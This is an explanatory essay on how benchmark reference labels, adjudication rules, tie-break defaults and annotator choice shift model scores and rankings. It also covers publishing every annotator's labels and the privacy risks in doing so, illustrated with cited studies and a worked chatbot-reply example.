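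The benchmark's owner had kept an unusually full annotation record, with two independent labellings of nearly every text, the reference that the project delivered as gold, and a second reference that expert reviewers made from scratch for about a tenth of the texts. The two references differ on 22% of the texts that have both. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's labels as if they were a system's output, using both references on the same 2,628 texts.

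| | Delivered reference | Reviewers' reference | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| First annotator's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

The first annotator has a clear lead under one reference and none under the other because of a default that no description of the benchmark mentioned. The project sent many disputed texts, but not all, for a third labelling. For the rest, its software kept the first annotator's labels in 98.7% of cases. This happened on 10.6% of all texts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. The delivered labels favoured the first annotator because of these unadjudicated disputes. In the disputes that did get a third labelling, they matched the second annotator's labels slightly more often than the first's (42.3% against 38.5%).

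The second annotator's score fell as well, which the default doesn't explain. It probably fell because the delivered reference is identical to one annotator's labels or the other's on 94.9% of the texts, so the project was partly scoring both annotators against their own work. The reviewers' reference didn't give either of them that advantage.

Most of the disputes were about conventions. When both annotators marked the same text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. They differed over where an item begins and ends, as when one marks "Dr. Anna Berg" and the other "Anna Berg" (an invented example from the paper). Neither is wrong unless a guideline specifies whether a title is part of a name, but exact matching gives no credit for the version that differs from the reference.

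The results varied by language. In Hindi, the first annotator's score fell by 7.55 points, turning a lead of 3.97 over the second annotator into a deficit of 1.30. The deficit is too small to show that the second annotator was better, but the change in the gap is statistically significant. In Swedish, the first annotator's score changed by only 0.78 points, with an interval from −7.42 to 6.58. This small change is not evidence against bias, because the reviewers' Swedish labels also happened to favour the first annotator, and switching between references can't reveal a bias they share.

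All these outputs are human labellings. The effect on models may be smaller, because a model contributes no labels to the reference and so is never scored against its own work. A model could still benefit if it had learned the first annotator's conventions, for example by training on other labels from the same project. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the self-scoring by keeping only texts where the delivered reference copied neither annotator. On the 135 remaining texts, the first annotator's lead was −0.09 points, with an interval from −4.52 to 4.51, which is too wide to show whether any lead remained.

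Hidden defaults in how graders read model outputs also affect scores. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examines how graders handle rambling responses that don't give a clear multiple-choice letter. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% when the grader matched unclear answers to an option and 52.2% when it treated them as no answer. Each of the three models that always gave clear letters scored the same under both rules, so a builder who tested only those models would have missed the problem.

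### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose publishing a reference-sensitivity band beside each benchmark's scores, to show how far the choice of reference alone can move them. Anyone with the annotation record can compute it:

1. Select the items that have at least two references a builder could reasonably have adopted.
2. Score each system's unchanged outputs against both references and subtract one score from the other.
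3. Draw a new sample of the items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference. Do this about 2,000 times to get a 95% interval.
4. Take the largest difference between references and report the upper end of its interval.

For the personal-information benchmark, this gives a band of 6.3 points. Kulshreshtha and colleagues warn that the figure is descriptive and not a threshold for statistical significance, because they picked the largest difference after seeing the results. Self-scoring also inflates it, and the band from the second annotator's scores is only 3.4 points. Other builders would do better to calculate their own band with the same method than to reuse this figure, since a project with a neutral rule for disputes might have almost no band.

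The band is a poor standard for judging the gap between two systems, although the paper uses it that way too. In Chinese, exchanging the references lowered one annotator's score by 7.06 points and the other's by 6.04, so the gap between them changed by only 1.02. The scores of models X and Y move by eight and ten points in opposite directions, so the gap moves by 18. A builder who wants to rank systems should therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 with the gap, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues did for the last row of the table.

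They also recommend the simpler test of counting how often the published labels match each annotator's. A large imbalance is a reason to look at how the project settled its disputes, but it doesn't prove bias, because an auditor who judges each dispute on its merits will side more often with the better annotator.

### Changing who labels

Replacing the annotators is a bigger change than resolving the same labels differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two annotator pools in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, choosing the better response or a tie.

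The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so a pool's label often depends on a tie-break. To avoid this, Jha first looked only at the 2,885 comparisons on which both pools agreed internally. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Some of this disagreement may have little to do with expertise, since two other crowdworkers might also have differed from the first two. With only two people per pool, the data cannot show how much is due to expertise.

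Even so, the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels put the six models in the same order. When the pool of annotators changes, a model loses some comparisons and wins others, and most of these changes cancel in the average. Jha found the same pattern in human judgements from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of items but ranked the six models identically.

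That stability depends on how far apart the models are. Changing the pool moved a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models swap places if the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but did not swap.

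Jha then estimated the risk for longer rankings by spacing more models evenly over the same range of win rates. With ten models, neighbours are 2.2 points apart and each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one swaps is about 1 − 0.80⁹, or 0.86. With 20 models, at least one swap is almost certain.

This estimate assumes that the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent across models, and that the spread measured on six models holds for others. For six evenly spaced models, the method gives a 28% chance of a changed ranking. Jha cites as support a separate test that resampled the real comparisons and also found a changed ranking 28% of the time, but the match looks like a coincidence. The test estimates how a different sample of comparisons would affect the real models, given the two pools at hand, rather than how another pool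 might affect evenly spaced ones. When the first method is applied to the real gaps, it gives about 60%. Crowded rankings are still fragile, but 0.86 is a rough guide rather than a measured rate.

The tie-break mattered more than the choice of pool. Jha tried several rules for comparisons on which a pool's two annotators disagreed:

| Rule when a pool's two annotators disagree | Pools name opposite winners | Models whose rank depends on the pool |
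|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer the first response, then the second, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer the second response, then a tie, then the first | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer the first response, then a tie, then the second | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Annotators chose the second response 1.78 times as often as the first, and Jha attributes the last result to that imbalance. Nobody would defend this rule on its merits, but a programmer might write it without thinking, much like the default that kept the first annotator's labels.

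### Weighting the annotators

A benchmark builder can also avoid choosing a single label for each disputed item. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each annotator tends to label and gives a system partial credit on disputed items. Its method, which builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

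Suppose the method estimates that 35% of the chatbot's replies are manipulative. A flags 90% of manipulative replies and 30% of harmless ones, while B flags 60% and 5%. If A flags a reply and B does not, the two possibilities have these weights:

manipulative: 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.126

harmless: 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.185

The probability that the reply is manipulative is therefore 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.185), or about 40%. The chatbot gets 0.6 points for the reply, whereas an auditor would have given it one point or none.

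Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether their method makes rankings less dependent on which annotators take part. On MT-Bench, with 65 annotators and about seven labels per response, they repeatedly ranked six models using random subsets of the annotators. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places under majority voting and 0.20 under their method. With all the annotators, both methods gave the same ranking. The method made no difference on two datasets of abusive conversations and summaries, but each compared only two systems, and their order never changed under any method.

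The new method did worse with few labels per item. On 39 medical summaries with two annotators each, ranks varied slightly more under the new method (0.59 places against 0.50). In simulations with three labels per item, its scores were further from the true scores than those from majority voting, although it did better with five or more. The method is therefore poorly suited to a benchmark like the company's, which has only annotators A and B.

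Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method assumes that each item has one correct label. It also assumes that annotators err independently, so it will treat a misunderstanding they all share as the truth. Stability is a limited goal, because a rule that always kept A's label would also be perfectly stable.

### When adjudication improves the reference

In the benchmarks discussed so far, the disputed labels were mostly equally defensible. In others, the first-round labels are plainly incomplete, and adjudication makes the scores more accurate. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. Of the 1,741 sections that contained claims, they agreed that only six contained an error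 and disagreed about 402.

Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no annotator had flagged. They sent 834 sections to two groups of adjudicators, medical experts and fact checkers, and each group reviewed all of them. Annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on nearly all of these sections. The experts confirmed an error in 692 and the fact checkers in 596.

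The table shows how the reference affects precision and recall, which is the share of the reference's errors that the annotator or model found.

| Reference | One first-round annotator's recall | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which first-round annotators agreed | – | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' rulings added | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| With fact checkers' rulings added | 20% | 90% | 80% |

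GPT-5 found over three times as many errors as a typical annotator. Nearly everything it flagged counts as a false alarm under the first reference, which uses the unadjudicated labels, but the adjudicators found that most of those flags were real errors. A hospital that relied on the first reference would have rejected GPT-5 as useless for detecting errors.

GPT-5 has an advantage in the last two rows because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. Cecil and Freedman checked this with new runs whose flags nobody had adjudicated. Against the experts' reference, GPT-5's typical precision fell to 82% and its recall to 67%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell to 83% and 59%. Both models still found far more errors than one annotator did.

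The 20% recall for annotators is less certain. The adjudicators knew that earlier reviewers had found problems in the excerpts, and they saw no random sample of unflagged sections, so there is no way to tell how often they would fault a correct section. They also used a broader definition of error. They could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error, but annotators had been told in the first-round guidelines that checking references was not part of the task, so such errors should not count as misses.

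Still, many of the missed errors were serious. Before reading any comments, the experts judged that 35% of the sections contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers labelled by medical specialists. Experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had flagged but the original labels had not. One concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, which could matter a great deal to a patient. Others, such as the use of stirrups during the procedure, probably fell outside what MedExpert set out to label, so the new labels are more complete but also broader in scope.

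### Medical experts and fact checkers

The two groups of adjudicators had different qualifications and instructions.

| | Medical experts | Fact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | General practitioners with checked credentials | People who had passed a fact-checking test |
| Basis for the ruling | Own knowledge and earlier reviewers' comments | A source they had to find and quote, and the comments |
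| Said at first that they needed to do research | 12% | 35% |
| Two adjudicators of the same kind agreed | 81% | 67% |

The experts' 81% agreement is barely above what chance would produce, because they ruled "error" so often. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is only 0.05 for the same pairs. Experts and fact checkers agreed 73% of the time, and when they differed, the expert was usually the one who saw an error.

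Experts can judge matters that published sources don't settle, but they rely on memory and can be swayed by a confident comment. In one section the chatbot listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. The expert first saw no error, then read GPT-5's objection, agreed with it and changed the ruling to a major error, which seems to have been right. Experts changed "no error" to "error" after reading the comments in 8% of all their judgements, and a persuasive but wrong comment could lead to the same change. Fact checkers cite a source that readers can check, but they may take a failed search as proof that a claim is false.

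The fact checker and the expert can also agree on a label for conflicting reasons. In one case, a chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calories. The fact checker called this a major error and cited a hospital leaflet that gives 30–50% extra for teenagers. The expert also ruled the section a major error, but commented that many children do need two to three times the usual intake. The answer key shows only that both found an error, so a model trained on it could learn either view of how many calories patients need.

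### Validating automatic judges

Builders often test an automatic judge by measuring how often it matches adjudicated human labels. If two labels were defensible and the auditor chose one, a judge that chose the other loses credit for a reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that this kind of validation can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

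The annotator pool affects the result too. Jha tested three judges from two companies, and all of them agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore incomplete without a description of who those people were. Jha could not explain the pattern, and three judges are too few to assume that it is general.

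Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) took more precautions than most in *TenetBench*. Their judge decides whether a model's answer breaches a particular clause of a Russian professional code, such as the code for notaries. They froze the judge before any human labels existed, so they could not tune it to match those labels. Specialists then labelled the answers, and an adjudicator settled disputes. When the judge decided whether answers to improper requests breached the clause, its agreement with the final labels was 0.92 by AC1 and 0.84 by kappa.

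The adjudicator still visibly changed the breach rate. The final labels recorded a breach in 13.6% of answers to legitimate requests, while a majority vote of three would have put the rate at 18.9%. A reader would compare the judge's rate with these figures to decide whether the judge is too strict. Anichkov and colleagues accept that agreement between the judge and the panel doesn't show that either is right.

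They also ran a test that needs no answer key. For 300 answers that the judge had ruled to be breaches, they replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed 91% of its rulings to "no breach". This shows that its verdicts depend on the clause and not just on how the answer sounds, but it doesn't show that the judge interprets the clause correctly.

### Claims of human-level performance

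Researchers often claim human-level performance by comparing a model's agreement with the gold labels to the agreement between two people. This favours the model, because a gold label that combines several opinions is less noisy than one person's label. Two annotators who each label 90% of replies correctly, with independent errors, agree on 82% of them. The majority of three such annotators is right on 97%, so a model that is also right 90% of the time matches that majority on 88%. The model appears to be six points better than people, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

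*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports ratings of 168 images by four people and an automatic judge. Weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 between the judge and each person. Between the judge and the majority of the four it was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. The comparisons with individuals show that the judge performs about as well as another person would, but the 0.73 doesn't show that it performs better.

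It is fairer to compare each person with the combined view of the others. In that study, each person's ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The judge's correlation with the average of all four was 0.70, so most of its apparent lead disappears. This comparison still slightly favors the judge, because an average of four is steadier than an average of three.

The bias can also favour people. The first annotator in the personal-information benchmark scored 91.62 against a reference that largely copied that annotator's own labels. A builder who published this score as the human baseline would be holding models to an inflated standard.

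A model that matched the reviewers on 60% of the adjudicated posts in the Arabic anxiety benchmark would beat the new annotator's 43.6%, but perhaps only because it shared the reviewers' habits.

### When one label is enough

A single adjudicated label is justified when a published rule settles the dispute, the auditor is qualified to apply it, and the disputes are too few to change the result.

The rule need not be the only reasonable one. The guidelines can include "Dr." in a name or leave it out, as long as they state the choice and the builder applies it everywhere. Anichkov and colleagues' labels have a stronger basis, because professional bodies wrote the clauses and their members have to follow them. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 18.9% shows that a written clause leaves some choices to the adjudicator.

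The qualifications an auditor needs depend on the question. A doctor can better judge whether advice could harm a patient, and a fact checker can better judge whether a cited article exists. If the benchmark counts both kinds of error, one auditor may not be enough.

How much the disputes matter depends on how close the models' scores are. If two models give different answers on only two disputed replies out of 100, changing the rulings can move the gap between their scores by at most four points, so the leading model stays ahead if its lead is five points. X and Y differ on nine disputed replies, so a gap of up to 18 points between them could depend on the auditor's rulings. A builder can also rescore the models on undisputed labels alone, as Im did, though that leaves out the hardest cases.

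If no published rule covers these disputes, readers can't see that the label depends on whose viewpoint was chosen. MultiPref's annotators had to say which of two responses was better, and credentials don't settle whether an expert's preference should outweigh an ordinary user's. Nor do they settle how to label the good-night reply if the company has never decided whether making a user feel guilty for leaving counts as manipulation. The auditor then decides for the company, and a customer choosing between X and Y can't tell that a more lenient auditor would have put the other model first.

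## Publishing every annotator's labels

If the company published A's and B's labels beside the auditor's rulings, a customer choosing between models X and Y could rescore both of them under a stricter or more lenient rule. Few builders publish that much. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of release, shown here for the chatbot's good-night reply:

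| What the builder publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| One label per item | The reply is manipulative |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | Half of them called it manipulative |
| Each annotator's labels, with a code instead of a name | A called it manipulative and B did not, and A is stricter on other replies too |
| The same labels, plus details such as age or race | A is 24 and B is 58 |

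At the second level, readers can see which items divided the annotators, but not whether the same person dissented each time. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge builders to publish individual labels, preferably anonymized, and to let users decide how to combine them. They also want builders to explain how they recruited annotators and assigned items to them, and to share the annotators' demographic details when they can do so responsibly. A year later, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022) warned in *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* that assuming a single truth can erase minority voices. They planned a public repository of datasets with every annotator's labels.

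### What papers report

Practice has changed slowly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing.

| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No method given for resolving disagreements | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
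| Expert, third annotator or discussion | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Disagreement kept as a label distribution | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| No agreement statistic given | 65.5% | 58.0% |
| Usable guidelines available | 20.1% | 39.8% |

The figures for agreement statistics come from the paper's counts. The paper's own percentages, 55.7% and 48.3%, are lower because they count a task more than once if it has several statistics.

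Papers now disclose much more about their instructions, but hardly more about what happened when annotators disagreed. Some had nothing to disclose, since a task with one annotator per item has no disagreements to resolve. The model's extraction is also imperfect, matching the researchers' final labels for how a task resolved disagreements about 80% of the time. Even so, only 14 of the 2,667 tasks kept disagreement as a distribution. The survey did not count how many teams released individual labels in a separate file, so the number of usable datasets may be higher.

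### Checking the builder's figures

With the individual labels, readers can recompute agreement for themselves, as they might want to for the Bangladesh crisis-sentiment benchmark. Two students labelled each of its 199,399 comments as positive, neutral or negative. They disagreed on 21.6% (about 43,000), which went to senior validators. The team logged these disagreements, but *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* doesn't list the logs or the students' initial labels among the released materials. It lists the comments with the posts they answered, timestamps, guidelines, scripts and the split into training and test data, and elsewhere adds the annotators' confidence scores.

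The paper reports 78.4% raw agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. But if the students used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final data, 78.4% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.66. The two figures may cover different comments, or the team may have used another version of kappa. Anyone with the missing initial labels could find out in minutes.

Keeping each annotator's labels can also show that a comparison with adjudicated labels flatters the model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that their model matched the adjudicated labels on 79.9% of fields, slightly above the 79.2% on which two people agreed. Because they had kept the individual labels, they could also compare the model with single annotators, whom it matched on only 74.8% of fields. The model was still slightly ahead on Krippendorff's alpha (0.60 against 0.59), so it remains fair to describe it as about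 as good as a person.

Users can also uncover hidden tie-break rules, like the default that Kulshreshtha and colleagues found, and test other rules of their own.

When a benchmark releases every annotator's labels, each lab can settle disagreements by its own rule. Scores produced under different rules aren't comparable, and a lab could try several rules and report the one that favors its model. The benchmark's builder can address both problems by publishing adjudicated labels alongside the individual ones and naming the adjudicated set as the official answer key. Every lab then reports a score on that key and lists any score under another rule beside it. Users who need a single label per item can also use the official key.

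### Finding whose views lose the vote

Prabhakaran and colleagues used individual labels to find out which annotators the majority label represents. In three datasets, on hate speech, emotion and sentiment, they calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority label. For the emotion disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. About a third of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment also agreed poorly with the majority. The sentiment annotators labelled about 40 texts each on average, and a kappa from 40 texts can easily be 0.3 too high or too low, so some of their low scores are probably due to chance.

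The sentiment dataset also records each annotator's race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. If we picked one Black and one White annotator at random, the Black annotator would have the lower kappa about 55% of the time. The published test also implies about 2,390 scores from 1,481 annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once and made the gap look more certain than it is. The result is modest evidence that majority voting favours one group, and finding it required each annotator's labels as well as the majority labels.

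*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports more specific patterns in DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to those of raters who applied a written policy, and Latino raters disagreed more with one another about explicit images. But the dataset has no demographic details for the policy raters, so nobody can separate the effect of knowing the policy from the effect of their backgrounds.

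Such analyses need demographic data, which can reveal who the annotators are. The people whose views a majority vote is most likely to hide are often the easiest to identify, because there are few of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, including the groups for Middle Eastern annotators, who numbered two, and non-binary annotators, of whom there was one. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists 119 raters for DICES-990, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, with only two in the category "non-binary/other". Someone who knew that a non-binary friend had taken part would have at least an even chance of picking out the friend's labels, and knowing the friend's age or ethnicity might be enough to tell the two raters apart. The raters made about 430 judgements each on average, so a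 correct guess could reveal a great deal about what that person finds offensive or dangerous.

Good documentation can create the same risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. It describes 14 annotators, including one Javanese person, one from Flores and one from Sumatra. A summary of these details helps readers judge whether the annotators understood the texts, but attaching the details to individual labels could identify people to anyone who knew the team. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data that they don't need.

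Builders can reduce the risk in several ways, each of which loses something:

- Broad categories protect people in small groups, but they also hide those groups from analysis.
- Publishing demographic totals separately from the labels describes the annotators, but it doesn't show which groups the majority overruled.
- New codes for each batch make it harder to assemble one person's record, and harder to see that the person was consistently strict.
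- An access agreement keeps the data detailed but limits who can check it.

Codes offer little protection when there are only two annotators. Im's colleagues could probably guess which labels were Im's. So the builder should explain what it will publish before labelling starts, and let people decline. The Bangladesh team had another reason for caution, because its 14 student annotators were judging political comments about a recent uprising in their own country. That would justify withholding the annotator codes and any demographic details, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the two initial labels, which reveal little about anyone without the codes.

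Contracts can also prevent publication. A company that buys labels from an outside firm may have agreed not to publish data about individual workers, and its customers' conversations may be confidential. Publication rights are easiest to negotiate before the work starts. A builder already bound by such a contract may still be able to publish the table of label pairs, which contains no conversations or personal details.

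### Mistakes that look like points of view

A critic could object that publishing every label makes carelessness look like diversity. QT30nonaggr, a dataset of arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, gives this objection some force. Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed had two trained annotators independently map the arguments in each of 67 excerpts. A senior analyst then compared the maps and sorted 1,402 disagreements into three kinds:

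| Kind of disagreement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error: an annotator broke a written rule | 907 | 65% |
| Fuzziness: the speaker's language was too vague to settle the matter | 288 | 20% |
| Ambiguity: the words had two distinct meanings | 207 | 15% |

Many of the errors were mundane, such as leaving "because" in a claim when the guidelines said to remove it. Treating all 1,402 disagreements as differences of view would misinterpret most of them.

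A single answer key would misrepresent the ambiguous cases. In July 2021 the politician Andy Burnham said on the programme that Covid cases were high but were not leading to hospital admissions, and ended with "So creeping up." One annotator took this to mean that cases were creeping up, and the other that deaths were. The analyst accepted both readings. An auditor who had to pick one would have removed the evidence that Burnham's remark was unclear.

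Hautli-Janisz and colleagues publish both maps with the analyst's classification. This answers much of the objection, because users can exclude the errors and study the rest. The classification is a kind of adjudication by one person, but readers who doubt it can judge the two maps for themselves.

How much to rely on adjudication depends on the task. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on 20 years of building Arabic datasets. Better guidelines and adjudication worked reasonably well for grammar and for correcting errors in texts, but badly for hate speech, where Arabic speakers from different countries and political backgrounds often sincerely disagreed about what was offensive. In a series of research competitions on fact-checking, annotators disagreed about which claims were worth checking because they used different criteria, such as whether the claim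 was important, whether someone could verify it, or whether a particular audience was likely to believe it. This is one researcher's recollection, without figures, but it suggests why benchmark builders should publish annotators' reasons as well as their labels.

### A record for one disputed reply

A useful record has one row for every judgement, including those that a later round replaced. The company's rows for the good-night reply might look like this:

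| Item | Person | Round | Guidelines | Label | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | A | First | v1 | Manipulative | 80% | "Already?" makes the user feel guilty |
| 37 | B | First | v1 | Not manipulative | 90% | Friendly small talk |
| 37 | A | Second | v2 | Manipulative | 90% | Rule 4: discourages the user from leaving |
| 37 | B | Second | v2 | Not manipulative | 60% | Rule 4 requires pressure, and there is hardly any |
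| 37 | Auditor | Before seeing the labels | v2 | Not manipulative | 55% | The chatbot does not ask the user to stay |
| 37 | Auditor | Final ruling | v3 | Manipulative | 70% | New rule 5: causing guilt after a goodbye is enough |

The answer key would contain only the last label. The full record shows that B's label never changed and that the auditor at first agreed with B. If the company had taken a majority vote of A, B and the auditor before the final ruling, the published label would have been "not manipulative".

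Readers can use the person's code to compare A's and B's thresholds across all 100 replies. The round shows which labels were independent and which followed a discussion, so readers know which to use for kappa. Without the guideline version, a user could think an annotator had changed their mind when the rule had changed. B's drop in confidence from 90% to 60% suggests that the new rule made the case harder, although people use confidence scales differently. The reasons matter most for distinguishing mistakes from differences of opinion, but they are free text, so someone has to check them for names and other personal details before publication.

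Along with the rows, the release should include the text of every version of the guidelines and exactly what the annotators saw, since B might have answered differently after reading the whole conversation. It should also include a file with the official label for each item and whether that label came from agreement, a ruling or a default in the software.

The builder should also keep labels that it later rejected. The Bangladesh team paused annotators whose agreement fell below a set level, reviewed their recent batches and had some of the comments labelled again. This is sensible quality control, but it can also remove people who consistently read the comments differently. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if the dataset still included the old labels, marked as withdrawn.

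### What two annotators cannot show

Even a perfect record from A and B would show only that a dispute exists, not how opinion is distributed. Suppose A and B are chosen at random from the chatbot's users. Their 30 disagreements could mean that users are evenly divided on 60 of the 100 replies and agree on the other 40, or that nearly one user in five disagrees with the rest on every reply. The expected number of disagreements is the same in both cases, but only the first indicates a problem with particular replies.

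For a single reply, the uncertainty is even greater. Suppose exactly half of the annotators call it manipulative, and that they are a random sample of users:

| Annotators | Call it manipulative | Plausible share of all users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% to 99% |
| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% |
| 72 | 36 | 38% to 62% |

Twenty annotators are enough to distinguish a reply that divides users from one that nearly everybody condemns, but too few to reliably distinguish a 40% minority from a 60% majority.

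*DCH-2* (Zeng and Sakai, 2021) contains 4,390 conversations between customers and company helpdesks on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Three annotators had labelled an earlier version. Zeng and Sakai then had students label every conversation again under new criteria, with 19 students on most conversations and 20 on the last 300. Each student rated whether the helpdesk had solved the problem, whether the customer was satisfied and how efficiently the two had worked together. Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.32.

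By the usual cut-offs, those labels would be unusable. Zeng and Sakai argue that such ratings often have no single right answer. For example, when a helpdesk promises to fix a software bug in the next version, some annotators find this acceptable and others don't. Zeng and Sakai therefore publish the distribution of ratings, and entrants in two research competitions built systems to predict it. Anyone who prefers one answer can take the most common rating. But some of the disagreement behind the low alphas could also come from careless work, and the distribution alone isn't enough to tell how much.

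DCH-2 also addresses another worry about publication, that developers might train their models on the answers. The test conversations from the two competitions were added to the published dataset afterwards, and the organisers of the next competition planned to use them for training. Researchers have to sign an agreement to get the data.

DICES has more annotators per item. *SimBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can predict how groups of people respond, describes DICES-990 as 990 conversations rated by 173 people in the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* counts only 119 raters, presumably because it uses a subset. In one conversation, a user says they are fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters judged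 whether the reply was unsafe for any reason. As with the good-night reply, one reader might find it reproachful and another polite.

With so many ratings, researchers can check whether disagreement comes from opposing camps or is spread more evenly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) compared the two DICES datasets with two older ones on toxic comments and hate speech. The older datasets had many polarizing items, whereas most DICES items were not polarized. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because a handful of annotators will split into two camps by chance much more often than 70 will. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that every dispute about safety is a clash between social groups.

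Adding annotators does not make a sample representative. DCH-2's annotators were Chinese students at one university in Tokyo, and their ratings of customer satisfaction may differ from the customers' own. DICES's two "non-binary/other" raters cannot speak for everyone in that category. A builder should describe the distribution of labels as the views of the particular people who gave them, and say how it found those people. A company that publishes A's and B's labels shows where they disagreed, but it has no grounds for advertising a diverse set of perspectives.

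Publishing labels is cheap compared with collecting them, so the cost of collection limits how many labels builders can publish. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling and adjudicating 72 tasks for their survey took about €6,300 of staff time. Moving from two annotators to 20 makes the labelling about ten times as expensive, and few companies will pay that for a whole benchmark. The company could instead collect 18 more labels on each of the 30 disputed replies and on a random ten of the 70 agreed ones, which takes 720 labels instead of 1,800. The sample needs to include agreed replies because two users picked at random from a population split 80 to 20 will agree 68% of the time.

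## Scoring models when several labels are kept

Suppose the company asks three more people about the good-night reply, and "manipulative" wins by three votes to two. The company now has five labels for the reply, but it still needs a score for each model. Models X and Y both call the reply manipulative, X with a probability of 0.60 and Y with 0.95. Builders can compare these answers with the labels in four ways:

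| Compare the model with | Question it answers | Model X (0.60) | Model Y (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label | Does the model give the label most annotators chose? | Correct | Correct |
| Each annotator's labels | Whose judgements does the model match? | Matches 3 of 5 | Matches 3 of 5 |
| The label distribution | Do the model's probabilities match the split among annotators? | Off by 0 | Off by 0.70 |
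| A set of acceptable labels | Does the model avoid labels that nobody could defend? | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The majority label suits a benchmark that needs one decision per reply, but a three-to-two vote then counts the same as a unanimous one.

### Each annotator separately

The builder scores the model against individual annotators by calculating how often it agrees with each one across the whole benchmark, then reports the lowest and highest agreement rates. Like the reference-sensitivity band, this range shows how much the score depends on whose labels the builder uses.

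For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects label YouTube comments as sexist or not. On the Moroccan test set, two annotators labelled 53–54% of comments sexist and the third labelled 35%. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, agreed with the first two on 83–85% of comments and with the third on 73%. For each of two smaller models that the researchers had trained on the dataset, agreement with the three annotators differed by at most three percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra still scored higher than either smaller model against the majority label, probably in part because the first two annotators outvote the third whenever they agree.

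The range is informative only if each annotator labelled many items. If 100 crowdworkers labelled about 40 items each, the best and worst figures would differ widely by chance alone.

### Matching the label distribution

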